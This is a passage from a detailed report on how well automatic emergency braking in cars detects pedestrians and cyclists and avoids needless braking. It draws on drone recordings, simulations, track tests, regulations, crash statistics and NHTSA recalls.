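| Place | Distance driven by cars | Usable braking events |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 |
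| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 |
| University campus | 124 km | 1 |

The 169 events at intersections amount to one every 3.6 kilometres. No driver would tolerate that rate, but it would be lower on an ordinary trip. A drone over an intersection records only the most complicated part of each journey, so the 602 kilometres leave out the quiet streets in between. The motorway figure is misleading in the other direction, since there was no braking over a distance almost 60 times as long. A manufacturer could therefore report a very low rate of false alarms per kilometre by testing mainly on motorways.

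Betschinske and Peters removed another 46 events with possible data errors, which left the 36 true and 168 false predictions reported earlier. The software used the recorded positions and speeds, with no camera or radar to introduce errors, so most of the false predictions came from assuming that people would keep moving as they were. A production system would add detection errors but would also have a better predictor than this deliberately simple one.

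### How far people agreed with the verdicts

Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched the events as moving rectangles seen from above. Before seeing the automatic verdict, they rated on a five-point scale whether each braking was correct. All three gave the same rating in 73 per cent of the events. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70, which researchers usually consider acceptable but not strong.

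The automatic verdicts differed from the human ratings by 0.31 points on average, while the three human raters differed from one another by about 0.40. After seeing the verdicts, the median reviewer strongly agreed with 96 per cent of the "false" ones and 89 per cent of the "true" ones. But seeing the verdicts first may have influenced the reviewers, and a large majority of events were clear false alarms that were easy to agree on.

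The reviewers disagreed far more about the brakings that the method classed as correct. At least one reviewer was neutral or disagreed in 21 of those 36 events, compared with 15 of the 168 false alarms. Eighteen of the 21 were the collisions mentioned earlier that a very small change in the car's acceleration or braking would have prevented. In the other three, the car would have reached the other person's path more than a second later than the software predicted. All 15 disputed false alarms were close passes, in which the car narrowly missed a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle.

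These disputes are over what counts as "required". Under the automatic verdicts, there are 4.7 false alarms for each correct braking. That ratio would fall to 3 if the 15 close passes counted as correct, or rise to 12.6 if the 21 disputed correct brakings counted as false alarms instead.

Betschinske and Peters suggest using the method to label events before people check them, and advise against replacing human reviewers with it for now. Unlike a human rating, the method makes the reason for each verdict visible. But it starts from the moments when the system brakes, so it cannot find missed interventions. It also cannot show how a cyclist would have reacted if the car had slowed. The published totals do not separate cyclists from pedestrians and cars.

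### A last-resort brake with 200,000 simulated crossings

A simulation can include collisions, which recordings of ordinary traffic almost never contain. Pan and colleagues tested their backup brake with 200,000 simulated crossings at car speeds of 3 to 30 km/h. In each, one target half a metre long crossed at a steady speed between 0.5 and 3 m/s. They ran every crossing without braking to see whether it ended in a collision, then again with braking from the moment the target entered the monitored area to see whether braking could have prevented one.

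| Type of crossing | Trials | System braked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 71,497 | 799 |
| Avoidable collision | 34,663 | 26,276 |
| Unavoidable collision | 93,840 | 12,400 |

The error rates in the earlier base-rate calculation come from these counts. The paper reports a precision of 97 per cent for the system, excluding unavoidable collisions. That figure depends on almost two-thirds of the simulated crossings ending in a collision. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so most of the system's braking there would be false alarms. The system braked in only 13 per cent of the unavoidable collisions, although braking might have reduced the force of some impacts.

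Every simulated target walks at a constant speed and never hesitates, stops at the edge or turns back, so the simulation does not test how the system reads intention. The 799 false alarms probably came from close passes, random errors the researchers added to the measurements, and braking before the system had a reliable estimate of the target's speed. A cyclist who rides up to the vehicle's path and stops just inside it could trigger a kind of false alarm that these trials do not include.

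The targets are also unlike most cyclists. The fastest moves at 3 m/s, which is slower than the average cyclist setting off from a stop in the Indianapolis recordings, and a bicycle is more than three times as long. The result for cyclists could therefore be quite different, because higher speed leaves the system less time and extra length increases the time a target takes to clear the vehicle's path.

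Another 200,000 simulated trials included a braking car ahead. Only 18 of them were harmless, and the system braked in four of those. A false-alarm rate based on 18 cases is almost useless, however many dangerous cases the simulation includes.

### A vision-language system that controls the car

In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) use CARLA, a driving simulator, to test an automated vehicle that responds to a pedestrian's predicted intention at a junction. When the pedestrian is less than 15 metres away, one model describes the camera image in words. A second model combines this description with the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian, compares them with six worked examples from PIE, and predicts whether the pedestrian will yield. If it predicts that the pedestrian will yield, the vehicle drives on under the simulator's standard autopilot. Otherwise, the vehicle brakes in four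 steps, from 0.2 g to 1 g as the distance shrinks, and starts braking earlier for children and older people.

In 112 simulated encounters, the system classified the pedestrian's intention correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a set of fixed rules. In a test with 200 encounters, it cut the false-alarm rate from 7.4 to 2.8 per cent. Those rates correspond to 8 and 3 needless brakings in 108 encounters with pedestrians who yielded. Chance could easily produce a difference of five events, and the true rate behind the 3 events could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8 per cent.

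The number of dangerous encounters fell much more, from 124 to 33. Better reading of intention may explain part of this, but the system also changed how the vehicle braked. The published distance limits allow gentle braking to begin up to 18.7 metres from an adult who will not yield, so the vehicle is already within braking range at the 15-metre trigger. Testing a fixed-rule system with the same four braking steps would show how much of the improvement came from the language models.

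The greatest limitation is that the pedestrians follow the simulator's standard walking program, so the system had to recognize what a program would do next. Real people glance at the driver, change their minds and react when the car slows. Pu and colleagues also tried the system on 24 real cases from PIE and report that it got 21 right (87.5 per cent). That is encouraging, but the worked examples also came from PIE, and 24 cases are too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

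The system normally queries its models about the pedestrian only once per encounter. If a pedestrian who seemed ready to yield then steps out, the vehicle depends on the autopilot to react. Querying the models again would help, but they take time to answer. The simulator advances in fixed steps and can wait for the software between them, so unless the researchers add a delay, the simulated vehicle travels no farther when an answer is slow. On a real road at 50 km/h, a car that can stop in 14.8 metres would have to brake almost as soon as it came within 15 metres of the pedestrian, leaving almost no time for the models to answer.

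## Track tests and safety rules

A track test uses a complete car, so the sensors, software and brakes must work together in real time. A dummy on a moving platform takes the place of a person, timed to meet the front of the car at a chosen point unless the car brakes. Consumer organizations turn the results into ratings, and regulators use similar tests to set the minimum a car must achieve.

### A dummy on a belt

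The European cyclist tests grew out of CATS, a project that the Dutch research institute TNO ran with partners from the car industry. *CATS Deliverable 5.1* (Uittenbogaard, Op den Camp and van Montfort, 2016) describes how the designers chose and checked the tests. A belt pulls a low platform carrying a dummy rider on a dummy bicycle. The dummy and bicycle come loose when the car hits them and can be put back together within minutes. From four seconds before the planned impact, the car must stay within 5 centimetres of its line and the dummy within 0.2 km/h of its set speed. In official tests, robots drive the car, and satellite positioning keeps it synchronized with the dummy.

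The dummy was harder to control than the car. A crosswind of about 11 m/s blew it over, so the team had to make some crossing runs with an empty platform. When the dummy rode ahead of the car, it drifted sideways, and the drift grew after each impact. The designers moved the planned impact point in one test from 20 to 25 per cent of the way across the car's front so that a drifting dummy would stay within the car's width.

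### How the impact point changes the difficulty

In the crossing tests, an impact point of 0 per cent is the edge of the car that the bicycle reaches first, and 50 per cent is the middle. The project originally used 0 per cent for a cyclist riding at 15 km/h from the near side of the road, and 50 per cent for one riding at 20 km/h from the far side. Trials and simulations showed that the two tests were about equally hard. The designers wanted one easier and one harder test, to separate good systems from average ones, so they changed the near-side impact point to 50 per cent and the far-side one to 25 per cent.

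Their simulations show why this works. The simulated car normally braked at a TTC of 1 second, but two other versions waited until the cyclist could no longer avoid the collision by braking. The table gives the TTC at which each version began to brake:

| What the software assumes | Near side, 0% (original) | Near side, 50% (final) | Far side, 50% (original) | Far side, 25% (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
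| Cyclist will not brake | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Cyclist can brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0.72 s | 0.95 s | 1.00 s | 0.90 s |
| Cyclist can brake at 7 m/s² | 0.56 s | 0.79 s | 0.77 s | 0.68 s |

The simulated car was 1.9 metres wide, and a cyclist at 15 km/h takes 0.23 seconds to cover half of that. A cyclist aimed at the middle of the car therefore reaches the point where they can no longer stop 0.23 seconds earlier than one aimed at the edge, so a car that waits until then to brake can do so 0.23 seconds sooner. The version of the system that waited longest to brake always hit the dummy with the original near-side impact point, but with the final one it stopped in time from speeds of up to 35 km/h. The far-side test became harder, with collisions starting at 30 km/h instead of 40. The report's conclusion describes both changes the wrong way round, but its summary and simulations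 both show that the near-side test became easier.

A car that allows for the possibility that the cyclist will brake does worse in these tests because the dummy never brakes. In the final near-side test, the version that assumed the cyclist would not brake avoided collisions at up to 55 km/h. A manufacturer that wants a good score therefore has a reason to assume that cyclists won't brake, although this causes more false alarms on the road.

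The conflict is smaller with realistic braking, since Dozza and colleagues' volunteers averaged less than half of 7 m/s² when they braked as hard as they could. At 3 m/s², a cyclist riding at 15 km/h needs 2.9 metres to stop. The published times fit a bicycle whose front wheel reaches 1.04 metres ahead of the point aimed at the car. In the final near-side test, the wheel is then 2.2 metres from the side of the car's path one second before impact, so the cyclist can't stop in time. With the original impact point, the wheel was 3.1 metres away and the cyclist could still just have stopped. Moving the impact point therefore removed much of the doubt about what the cyclist would do.

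### Legs that do not move

The project also tested a 2015 Volvo XC90 with a radar and a camera. In most of the crossing runs with the dummy at 10 km/h or less, the car avoided the collision or reduced its speed. With the dummy at 15 or 20 km/h, it did not brake, though it usually warned the driver.

According to Volvo, the system brakes only when the radar and camera detections both have high confidence, to avoid false alarms. The camera identified the dummy as a cyclist but did not reach high confidence soon enough, partly because its software checked for a full turn of the pedals and the dummy's legs were still. The dummy's designers had chosen still legs because observation studies showed that many cyclists stop pedalling when they cross a road. They kept the legs still but changed the pose so that one foot was up and the other down.

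In the Indianapolis recordings, 83 per cent of crossing cyclists were pedalling, so a test using a dummy with still legs may understate how well a system would work with most American riders. But a precaution against false alarms had caused the car to miss interventions, and this result also suggests that it would have been slow to brake for a coasting rider.

An American track test of a different car found that pedalling made almost no difference to how well the system worked. Good, Krutilla and colleagues published the results in 2017, from 89 usable runs in which a car on general sale approached a dummy cyclist from behind. The dummy could pedal, and its metal-fabric skin reflected radar as a human body does. The system worked better when the impact point was the middle of the car's front than when it was a quarter of the way in from the right. It was most effective with the cyclist moving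 at about 19 km/h, close to the median speed in the Indianapolis recordings. The team concluded that the system offered only limited benefits to any but the oldest riders, who are the most easily injured.

### The current Euro NCAP scenarios

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, now uses its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which took effect in January 2026. MathWorks, whose software simulates the tests, lists these scenarios for 2026 to 2028:

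| Situation | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the far side | Adult (CPFA) | Adult (CBFA) |
| Crosses from the near side | Adult (CPNA) | Adult (CBNA) |
| Crosses from the near side, hidden at first | Child (CPNCO) | Adult (CBNAO) |
| Moves along the road ahead of the car | Adult (CPLA) | Adult (CBLA) |
| Crosses a road the car is turning into | Four versions (CPTA) | Four versions (CBTA) |

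The four turning versions differ in which side the person comes from and whether the person moves in the car's original direction or the opposite one. A separate group of low-speed tests covers cyclist dooring, in which someone opens a car door in front of a rider.

Euro NCAP has also begun to vary the scenarios. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) change the dummy's speed or the car's starting position, or add roadside clutter, an obstruction or glare. In one variation, the near-side pedestrian moves at 8 km/h and the impact point is a quarter of the way across the car's front. A system tuned to a few exact speeds and positions is more likely to fail such tests, so a good score is better evidence of how the car will perform elsewhere. But these tests still measure how well the car avoids people it would otherwise hit.

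The 1.7-second threshold for warnings about a cyclist ahead, which Rasch and Dozza used as a benchmark, comes from earlier Euro NCAP protocols that have since been replaced. It is best treated as a historical figure that indicates what designers were aiming for when they tuned many of the cars now on the road.

### Two American-market cars and the cyclist ahead at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested how cars respond to cyclists when no American rule or rating programme covered this. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems that respond*, used a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester. In daylight, both cars avoided or almost avoided a bicycle crossing at 15 km/h when they approached at 40, 50 and 60 km/h. They did equally well when they approached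 a slower bicycle ahead at 50, 60 and 70 km/h, by day and at night with high beams. At night with low beams, they slowed only slightly before reaching the bicycle ahead.

That weakness matters because the car and the bicycle were on parallel paths in 57 per cent of the fatal crashes in the American data. Misreading intention cannot explain it, because the same dummy moved in the same way under both kinds of headlight. The car presumably recognized the dummy too late, or with too little confidence to brake.

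The crossing tests leave out the most common kind of crossing crash. In the crash investigations that Kidd and colleagues examined, the car was most often travelling at 20 km/h or less. On a collision course at that speed, a cyclist riding at 15 km/h stays at least 37 degrees to one side of straight ahead, compared with 21 degrees when the car is going at 40 km/h. In the CATS simulations, a system that could detect only 24 degrees to each side braked for the near-side cyclist at 40 km/h and above, but not at lower speeds. A car can therefore pass the tests at 40 to 60 km/h and still fail to detect a cyclist when it is moving slowly at a junction.

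### Reflective clothing

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC reported a failure in its tests of six new cars in the dark. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) lists the cars as the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra.

| Dummy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided it |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothing | Almost all reacted too late or not at all |
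| Child in dark clothing | All six cars detected it |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Almost all failed |

Only the Mercedes avoided a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. ADAC suspects that the sensors work but the software fails to classify the bright reflection as a pedestrian. This is a failure of detection rather than of reading intention, because changing the child's clothes was enough to cause it. Better prediction of the child's movements would not have helped, since a system must recognize a person before it can predict their movements.

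ADAC set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results cannot be compared directly between cars (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC-Studie*). High-visibility clothing also produced mixed results in a test of four cars by the American motoring club AAA, in which an adult dummy crossed in front of cars travelling at 40 km/h (AASHTO Journal, *AAA*). ADAC still advises people to wear such clothing, because the protection of being visible to human drivers outweighs the danger of a missed intervention.

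Neither the tests required by law nor Euro NCAP's tests included different kinds of clothing. The cars that failed had learned to recognize people dressed like the test dummies, or at least nobody had checked that they could recognize people dressed differently. Cars may also fail in other situations the tests leave out, such as when a cyclist stops.

### What the American and UN rules require

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 will require forward collision warning and AEB on almost all new light vehicles. AEB must operate at speeds of up to 145 km/h when there is a vehicle ahead. The standard also includes tests with pedestrian dummies, which the car must not touch, but no tests with cyclists. The dummies include an adult walking across from the right, an adult running across from the left, a child running out from behind parked cars, and others standing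 in the lane or walking along it. Some of the tests take place in the dark.

UN Regulation 152 includes cyclists. Its bicycle dummy crosses at 15 km/h, the same speed as in the CATS near-side test. The system must work for pedestrians and cyclists at car speeds of 20 to 60 km/h.

Both rules also address false alarms. The American standard has two false-activation tests, each at 80 km/h:

- The car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind that covers a hole in the road, measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick.
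- The car drives between two parked cars that stand 4.5 metres apart.

In both the steel plate test and the parked car test, the system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. The plate reflects radar strongly, so that test checks for detection errors. The parked car test checks whether the system accounts for lateral position, since a car 1.8 metres wide has 1.35 metres of clearance on each side. Neither test involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The limit allows gentle braking, so a system that added 2 m/s² for the steel plate would still pass.

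The UN rule instead places a general duty on manufacturers to design the system to minimise unnecessary warnings and avoid braking when no collision is imminent. They must demonstrate this to the authority that approves the car, covering scenarios that include turning in front of an oncoming car that has stopped, following a car that turns off, and changing lanes before roadworks. In another scenario, the car takes a tight bend where a parked car, a pedestrian dummy or a bicycle dummy stands behind the guard rail, directly ahead of the car until it turns.

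That last scenario is the most similar in either rule to the case of the person at the kerb, but the dummy is stationary and the system only has to predict that the car will follow the bend. Neither rule includes a scenario in which a pedestrian or cyclist approaches the car's path and then stops.

A system could therefore brake hard for everyone who walked or rode up to the kerb and still pass both American false-activation tests. It would also do well in every crossing test, because everyone in those tests crosses. In principle, the UN rule's general duty covers needless braking at the kerb, but the rule sets no scenario or pass mark for it, so the outcome depends on what the manufacturer chooses to demonstrate and what the authority asks to see.

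### Testing with a cyclist who stops

The missing test would need little new equipment. The CATS platform already slowed the dummy at 2.5 m/s² near the end of its belt, within the range Dozza and colleagues measured for real cyclists. Testers could run the near-side scenario many times and have the dummy stop beside the car's path in randomly chosen runs. A car would pass only if it braked for the dummies that crossed and did not brake hard for those that stopped.

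The hard part is deciding when the dummy should begin to slow. The earlier braking calculation showed that a rider who stops comfortably has clearly slowed by the time the car must brake, while one who brakes late and hard may still be moving like someone who is going to cross. To reliably avoid braking for dummies that stop late, a car would also have to fail to brake for some that cross, so a fair test would have to use the comfortable stop.

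Even this test would check only how well the car reads motion. A computer fixes the dummy's movement before the run starts, so there is no intention to read. The dummy doesn't look at the car, hesitate, or set off again when the car slows. A system that had learned from real traffic to expect a turned head before a crossing might even do worse with a dummy that faces straight ahead, just as the Volvo did worse with one that didn't pedal.

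Track tests are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. The earlier base-rate example called for a rate of one false alarm in 10,500 harmless encounters. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 31,500 harmless runs in a row without a false alarm. A few runs can expose a system that always brakes at the kerb, but measuring how often a good system brakes there unnecessarily requires recordings from ordinary driving.

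### The proposed delay in the United States

On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply with Standard No. 127, its automatic emergency braking rule. According to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the main deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The extension is still a proposal, despite the title, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

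NHTSA's main evidence concerns missed interventions. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA gives no figures on false alarms in the announcement, but asks for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of braking unexpectedly. Fixing missed interventions can add false alarms. If a car narrowly fails a crossing test, its manufacturer can make it pass by lowering the threshold for braking, and neither false-activation test would reveal the extra braking at the kerb.

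Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety, consumer and medical groups and insurers, opposes the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. She says that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds it inconsistent to delay the rule while the government speeds up the introduction of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too. She cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives a year.

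The 90 per cent figure counts cars that have AEB, whether or not they could pass the new tests, so it is weaker support than it seems. Chase's point about lives is stronger, though the harm from waiting depends on how much manufacturers improve their systems in the meantime. She also warns against weakening the rule's requirements during the review. Adding a test with a pedestrian who stops at the kerb would make the rule stricter. The data NHTSA has requested could show how much the rule needs such a test, provided manufacturers report needless braking for people separately from braking for steel plates and parked cars.

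## Crash records, complaints and recalls

Police usually write a report when a car hits a pedestrian, so researchers can count the collisions that AEB failed to prevent. When a car brakes unnecessarily and nobody is hurt, there is no report unless the driver complains. The public evidence on cars with human drivers is therefore much better for missed interventions than for false alarms.

### How many crashes AEB prevents

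*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared American cars that had optional pedestrian-detecting AEB with cars of the same models that did not. The comparison covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. The equipped cars had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes per year of insurance cover, and 30 per cent fewer that caused injury, after adjustment for headlight quality and the drivers' age and sex.

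Nearly 650 of the crashes had enough detail for a closer analysis, which IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) summarizes:

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without lighting | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
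| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

Some of these groups are small, so "none" means that Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit. The result for unlit roads probably reflects failures to detect pedestrians, because darkness hides them from a camera whatever they intend to do. This result matters because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

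For cyclists, the best evidence comes from Sweden. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, did not know how far each car had been driven. They used the number of cars hit from behind as a substitute, on the assumption that AEB does not affect how often that happens:

| | Cars with cyclist-detecting AEB | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|
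| Hit a cyclist | 379 | 2,959 |
| Were hit from behind | 786 | 4,898 |
| Cyclists hit per car hit from behind | 0.482 | 0.604 |

The ratio is 20 per cent lower for cars with AEB, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The result for pedestrians is almost identical.

The assumption behind this method is questionable, because needless braking can cause a car to be hit from behind. If AEB made such crashes 5 per cent more common, the true reduction in cyclist crashes would be 16 per cent. Cicchino's results suggest that any such bias is small. Her second method, which also used cars hit from behind as the comparison, gave a reduction of 25 per cent, close to the 27 per cent from insurance records.

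In Sweden, cars with AEB had 34 per cent fewer crashes with cyclists on straight roads. The reduction at intersections was 12.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. Crashes with pedestrians fell by 34 per cent at intersections and by an uncertain 11 per cent on straight roads.

A much larger American analysis found a smaller effect. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), combines carmakers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles with police reports of crashes in 16 states. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs by 8.5 per cent, whereas AEB reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. An earlier PARTS analysis, described in MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking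 Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, had put the reduction from pedestrian AEB at 9 per cent.

Part of the gap between Cicchino's 27 per cent and PARTS's 8.5 per cent may arise because PARTS included cyclists, whom many older systems could not detect. But even if half the victims were cyclists and AEB prevented none of their crashes, Cicchino's figure would fall only to 13.5 per cent. Her comparison within the same models controls better for differences between cars, while PARTS covers many more models and crashes. It seems safest to conclude that AEB has prevented between a tenth and a quarter of these crashes. None of the studies' data showed whether a driver had switched the system off.

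### The crashes that remain

Amin and colleagues did not find milder injuries in hospital records among people hit by cars with AEB. Among cyclists, 6.2 per cent of those hit by cars with AEB had serious injuries, compared with 7.7 per cent of those hit by cars without it. For pedestrians the figures were 12.3 and 11.9 per cent. We would expect milder injuries if AEB often braked too late to avoid a collision but early enough to soften it.

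Amin and colleagues suggest that AEB may have worked very well in one in five potential crashes and done nothing in the rest. They say manufacturers may make the systems too cautious about braking, to avoid repeated false alarms. That would fit the high thresholds described earlier, but the researchers had no recordings of when the cars braked. The hospital data include only 145 cyclists hit by cars with AEB, of whom nine were seriously injured, so AEB could have halved the rate of serious injury without a clear difference in the data. AEB could also turn severe crashes into mild ones and prevent some mild ones, which would leave the mix of injuries much the same.

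Kidd and colleagues estimate that systems that performed well in every crossing and parallel scenario could address 28,600 police-reported cyclist crashes a year in the United States, 600 of them fatal. That is about 90 per cent of the crashes between one passenger vehicle and one cyclist. The estimate is an upper limit, because some cyclists come into view too late for any system to stop the car.

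### Where victims were before impact

To find out how late victims become visible, Lenard, Welsh and Danton (2018), in *Time-to-collision analysis of pedestrian and pedal-cycle accidents*, reconstructed the last seconds before cars hit 175 pedestrians and 127 cyclists in two parts of England between 2000 and 2010. Investigators had gone to the scene with the emergency services. The researchers worked backwards from each car's speed before impact or emergency braking, assuming steady speed, braking or acceleration.

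| Time before impact | Median distance, pedestrians | Driver's view blocked, pedestrians | Median distance, cyclists | Driver's view blocked, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 35 m | 90 (51%) | 22 m | 38 (30%) |
| 2 seconds | 23 m | 66 (38%) | 15 m | 31 (24%) |
| 1 second | 11 m | 25 (14%) | 8 m | 19 (15%) |

Other vehicles and roadside objects usually blocked the view. A car at 50 km/h must start braking at a time to collision (TTC) of at least 1.07 seconds to avoid a crash, so it could not have avoided the people who were still hidden one second before impact. Braking late would still have made some impacts less severe.

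Many cyclists were also far to one side. About nine in ten pedestrians were within 25 degrees of straight ahead, but only about half the cyclists were. The counts that Lenard and colleagues give for each angle show how many people a forward sensor could have had in clear view two seconds before impact:

| Sensor's field of view | Pedestrians in clear view | Cyclists in clear view |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 107 of 175 (61%) | 56 of 127 (44%) |
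| 120 degrees | 109 of 175 (62%) | 74 of 127 (58%) |
| All round | 109 of 175 (62%) | 96 of 127 (76%) |

A wider view would have made almost no difference for pedestrians, but an all-round view would have made another 40 cyclists visible. In the table, the sensor's view counts as blocked whenever the driver's was, which is reasonable for a camera behind the windscreen. The speeds are estimates. Only one of the 127 cyclists died, so the sample provides little evidence about fatal crashes.

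Dashboard cameras give a more direct record. *Analysis of Driver and Cyclist Responses in Car-to-Cyclist Conflicts*, a Japanese thesis by Zhao, describes two main kinds of collision at intersections: those in which the cyclist appeared suddenly and left the driver little time, and those in which the driver had time but was looking elsewhere and braked late. When Zhao reconstructed the collisions with a simulated AEB that had a 90-degree view and a half-second delay, the system avoided half of them. It prevented collisions where the driver had braked late, but even an ideal system with an all-round view and no delay could not avoid those in which a cyclist suddenly appeared from behind an obstacle.

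### How much better reading of intention could prevent

These studies do not count the crashes that a better reading of intention would prevent, but the reconstructions suggest that the number is limited. In the UK data, it could have helped at most 76 per cent of the cyclists and 62 per cent of the pedestrians, because the rest were still hidden two seconds before impact. For many of those in view, a system could have relied on their motion alone.

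As calculated earlier, a car travelling at less than about 48 km/h can wait until a typical crossing cyclist no longer has room to stop and still avoid the collision. In the American crash investigations, cars in crossing crashes were most often travelling at 20 km/h or less. The English cyclists were also close to the car, and the median distance shrank by about 7 metres per second, or roughly 25 km/h. A wider field of view would probably have helped most of these riders more than better prediction.

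There is more room for improvement with pedestrians. By a similar calculation, a walking pedestrian can still stop at the moment the car must brake if the car is travelling faster than roughly 42 to 52 km/h. The median distances imply a car speed of about 43 km/h, so in a fair number of these crashes the pedestrian's intention was probably still uncertain when the car had to brake.

People who set off from a standstill are the main exception at lower speeds, because their motion gives little warning. The English tables do not count them separately. Of the 76 cyclists on crossing paths, 67 were riding straight ahead, but some of those 67 may have just started from a stop.

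Better prediction could also help indirectly. If manufacturers have set AEB's braking threshold high because it would otherwise brake for too many people who stop at the kerb, a system that recognized those people could use a lower threshold for everyone else. Crash records cannot show how large that gain would be.

### Investigations and recalls over needless braking

When enough owners complain, NHTSA may open a preliminary evaluation and then upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. The four main car cases differ in size but produced similar numbers of reports per car:

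| Cars | Number of cars | Reports | Reports per 1,000 cars | Crashes | Reports of injury | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V 2017–2022 and Accord 2018–2022 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight 2019–2022 and Passport 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas 2018–2019 | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 | 8 | Engineering analysis of the 2019 cars since December 2024 |
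| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | Recall since May 2026 |

NHTSA itself had received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord. Carrier Management (2024) reports a total of 2,876 consumer complaints, but that figure appears to include reports from Honda, with duplicates removed. Both Honda investigations appear to still be open. The follow-up file on the 2019 Atlas, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), covers 187 of the Atlas reports, including one crash, and lists the investigation as pending, with no recall so far.

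General Motors has also recalled 55,755 vehicles because their emergency braking can activate unexpectedly. It had repaired 51,920 of them by April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026). A separate investigation of 250,000 Daimler heavy trucks covers 24 crashes and one report of a death. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) reports that a different supplier's AEB on the same truck models had drawn far fewer claims. The system's design therefore seems to make a large difference.

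About one in 60 reports on the CR-V and Accord involved a crash, and one in 90 on the Hyundais. The typical false alarm is less dangerous than these shares suggest, because a driver who has crashed is much more likely to file a report than one who was only startled.

### What the cars braked for

The published summaries do not attribute any of these cases to a misread pedestrian or cyclist, or to shadows, metal plates or other particular objects. In the files on the Insight and Passport and the Atlas, owners describe braking with no apparent obstruction in the car's path. That suggests a detection error, but the system could also have misread a pedestrian who walked up to the kerb and stopped. She would not have been in the car's path, and the driver may not have noticed her.

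Hyundai's recall is the only one of the four car cases with a published cause. The front-camera software is too sensitive to how close objects ahead are, so the car brakes sooner than it should, according to 600 WREC's *Hyundai Recalls Over 421,000 Vehicles To Fix Issue* (2026). Hyundai's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), describes braking "earlier than the operator's expectation". The object may therefore be real and the braking still unjustified because it comes too early. In all four Hyundai crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, according to Consumer Reports (2026). The remedy is a free software update.

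Honda and Volkswagen told NHTSA that some customers may not have properly understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Both sides may be right about the same event if the system braked as its designers intended but the driver saw no reason for it to brake. Investigators would need the sensor data from the moment of braking to settle the question, which complaints do not include.

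The lack of cases traced to misread intention is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. A driver who sees someone at the kerb when the car brakes can guess why it braked, and is probably less likely to complain than one who sees an empty road. If so, complaints over-represent detection errors.

### Why measured rates are scarce

Researchers need both the number of false activations and the distance driven to calculate how often AEB brakes needlessly, and complaints provide neither. If we assume, for illustration, that each recalled Hyundai had covered 10,000 kilometres, the 376 reports would amount to one every 11 million kilometres. By contrast, the prototype bus AEB in London would have braked once every 23 kilometres, and the simple AEB replayed on drone recordings braked once every 3.6 kilometres at intersections. Neither was a finished product, so the true rate for production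 cars could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

Hyundai's recall also suggests that complaints miss many defective cars. The company estimates that about 1 per cent of the recalled vehicles, or some 4,200 cars, have the defect. Even if every report concerned a different defective car, only about one in 11 of those cars was reported.

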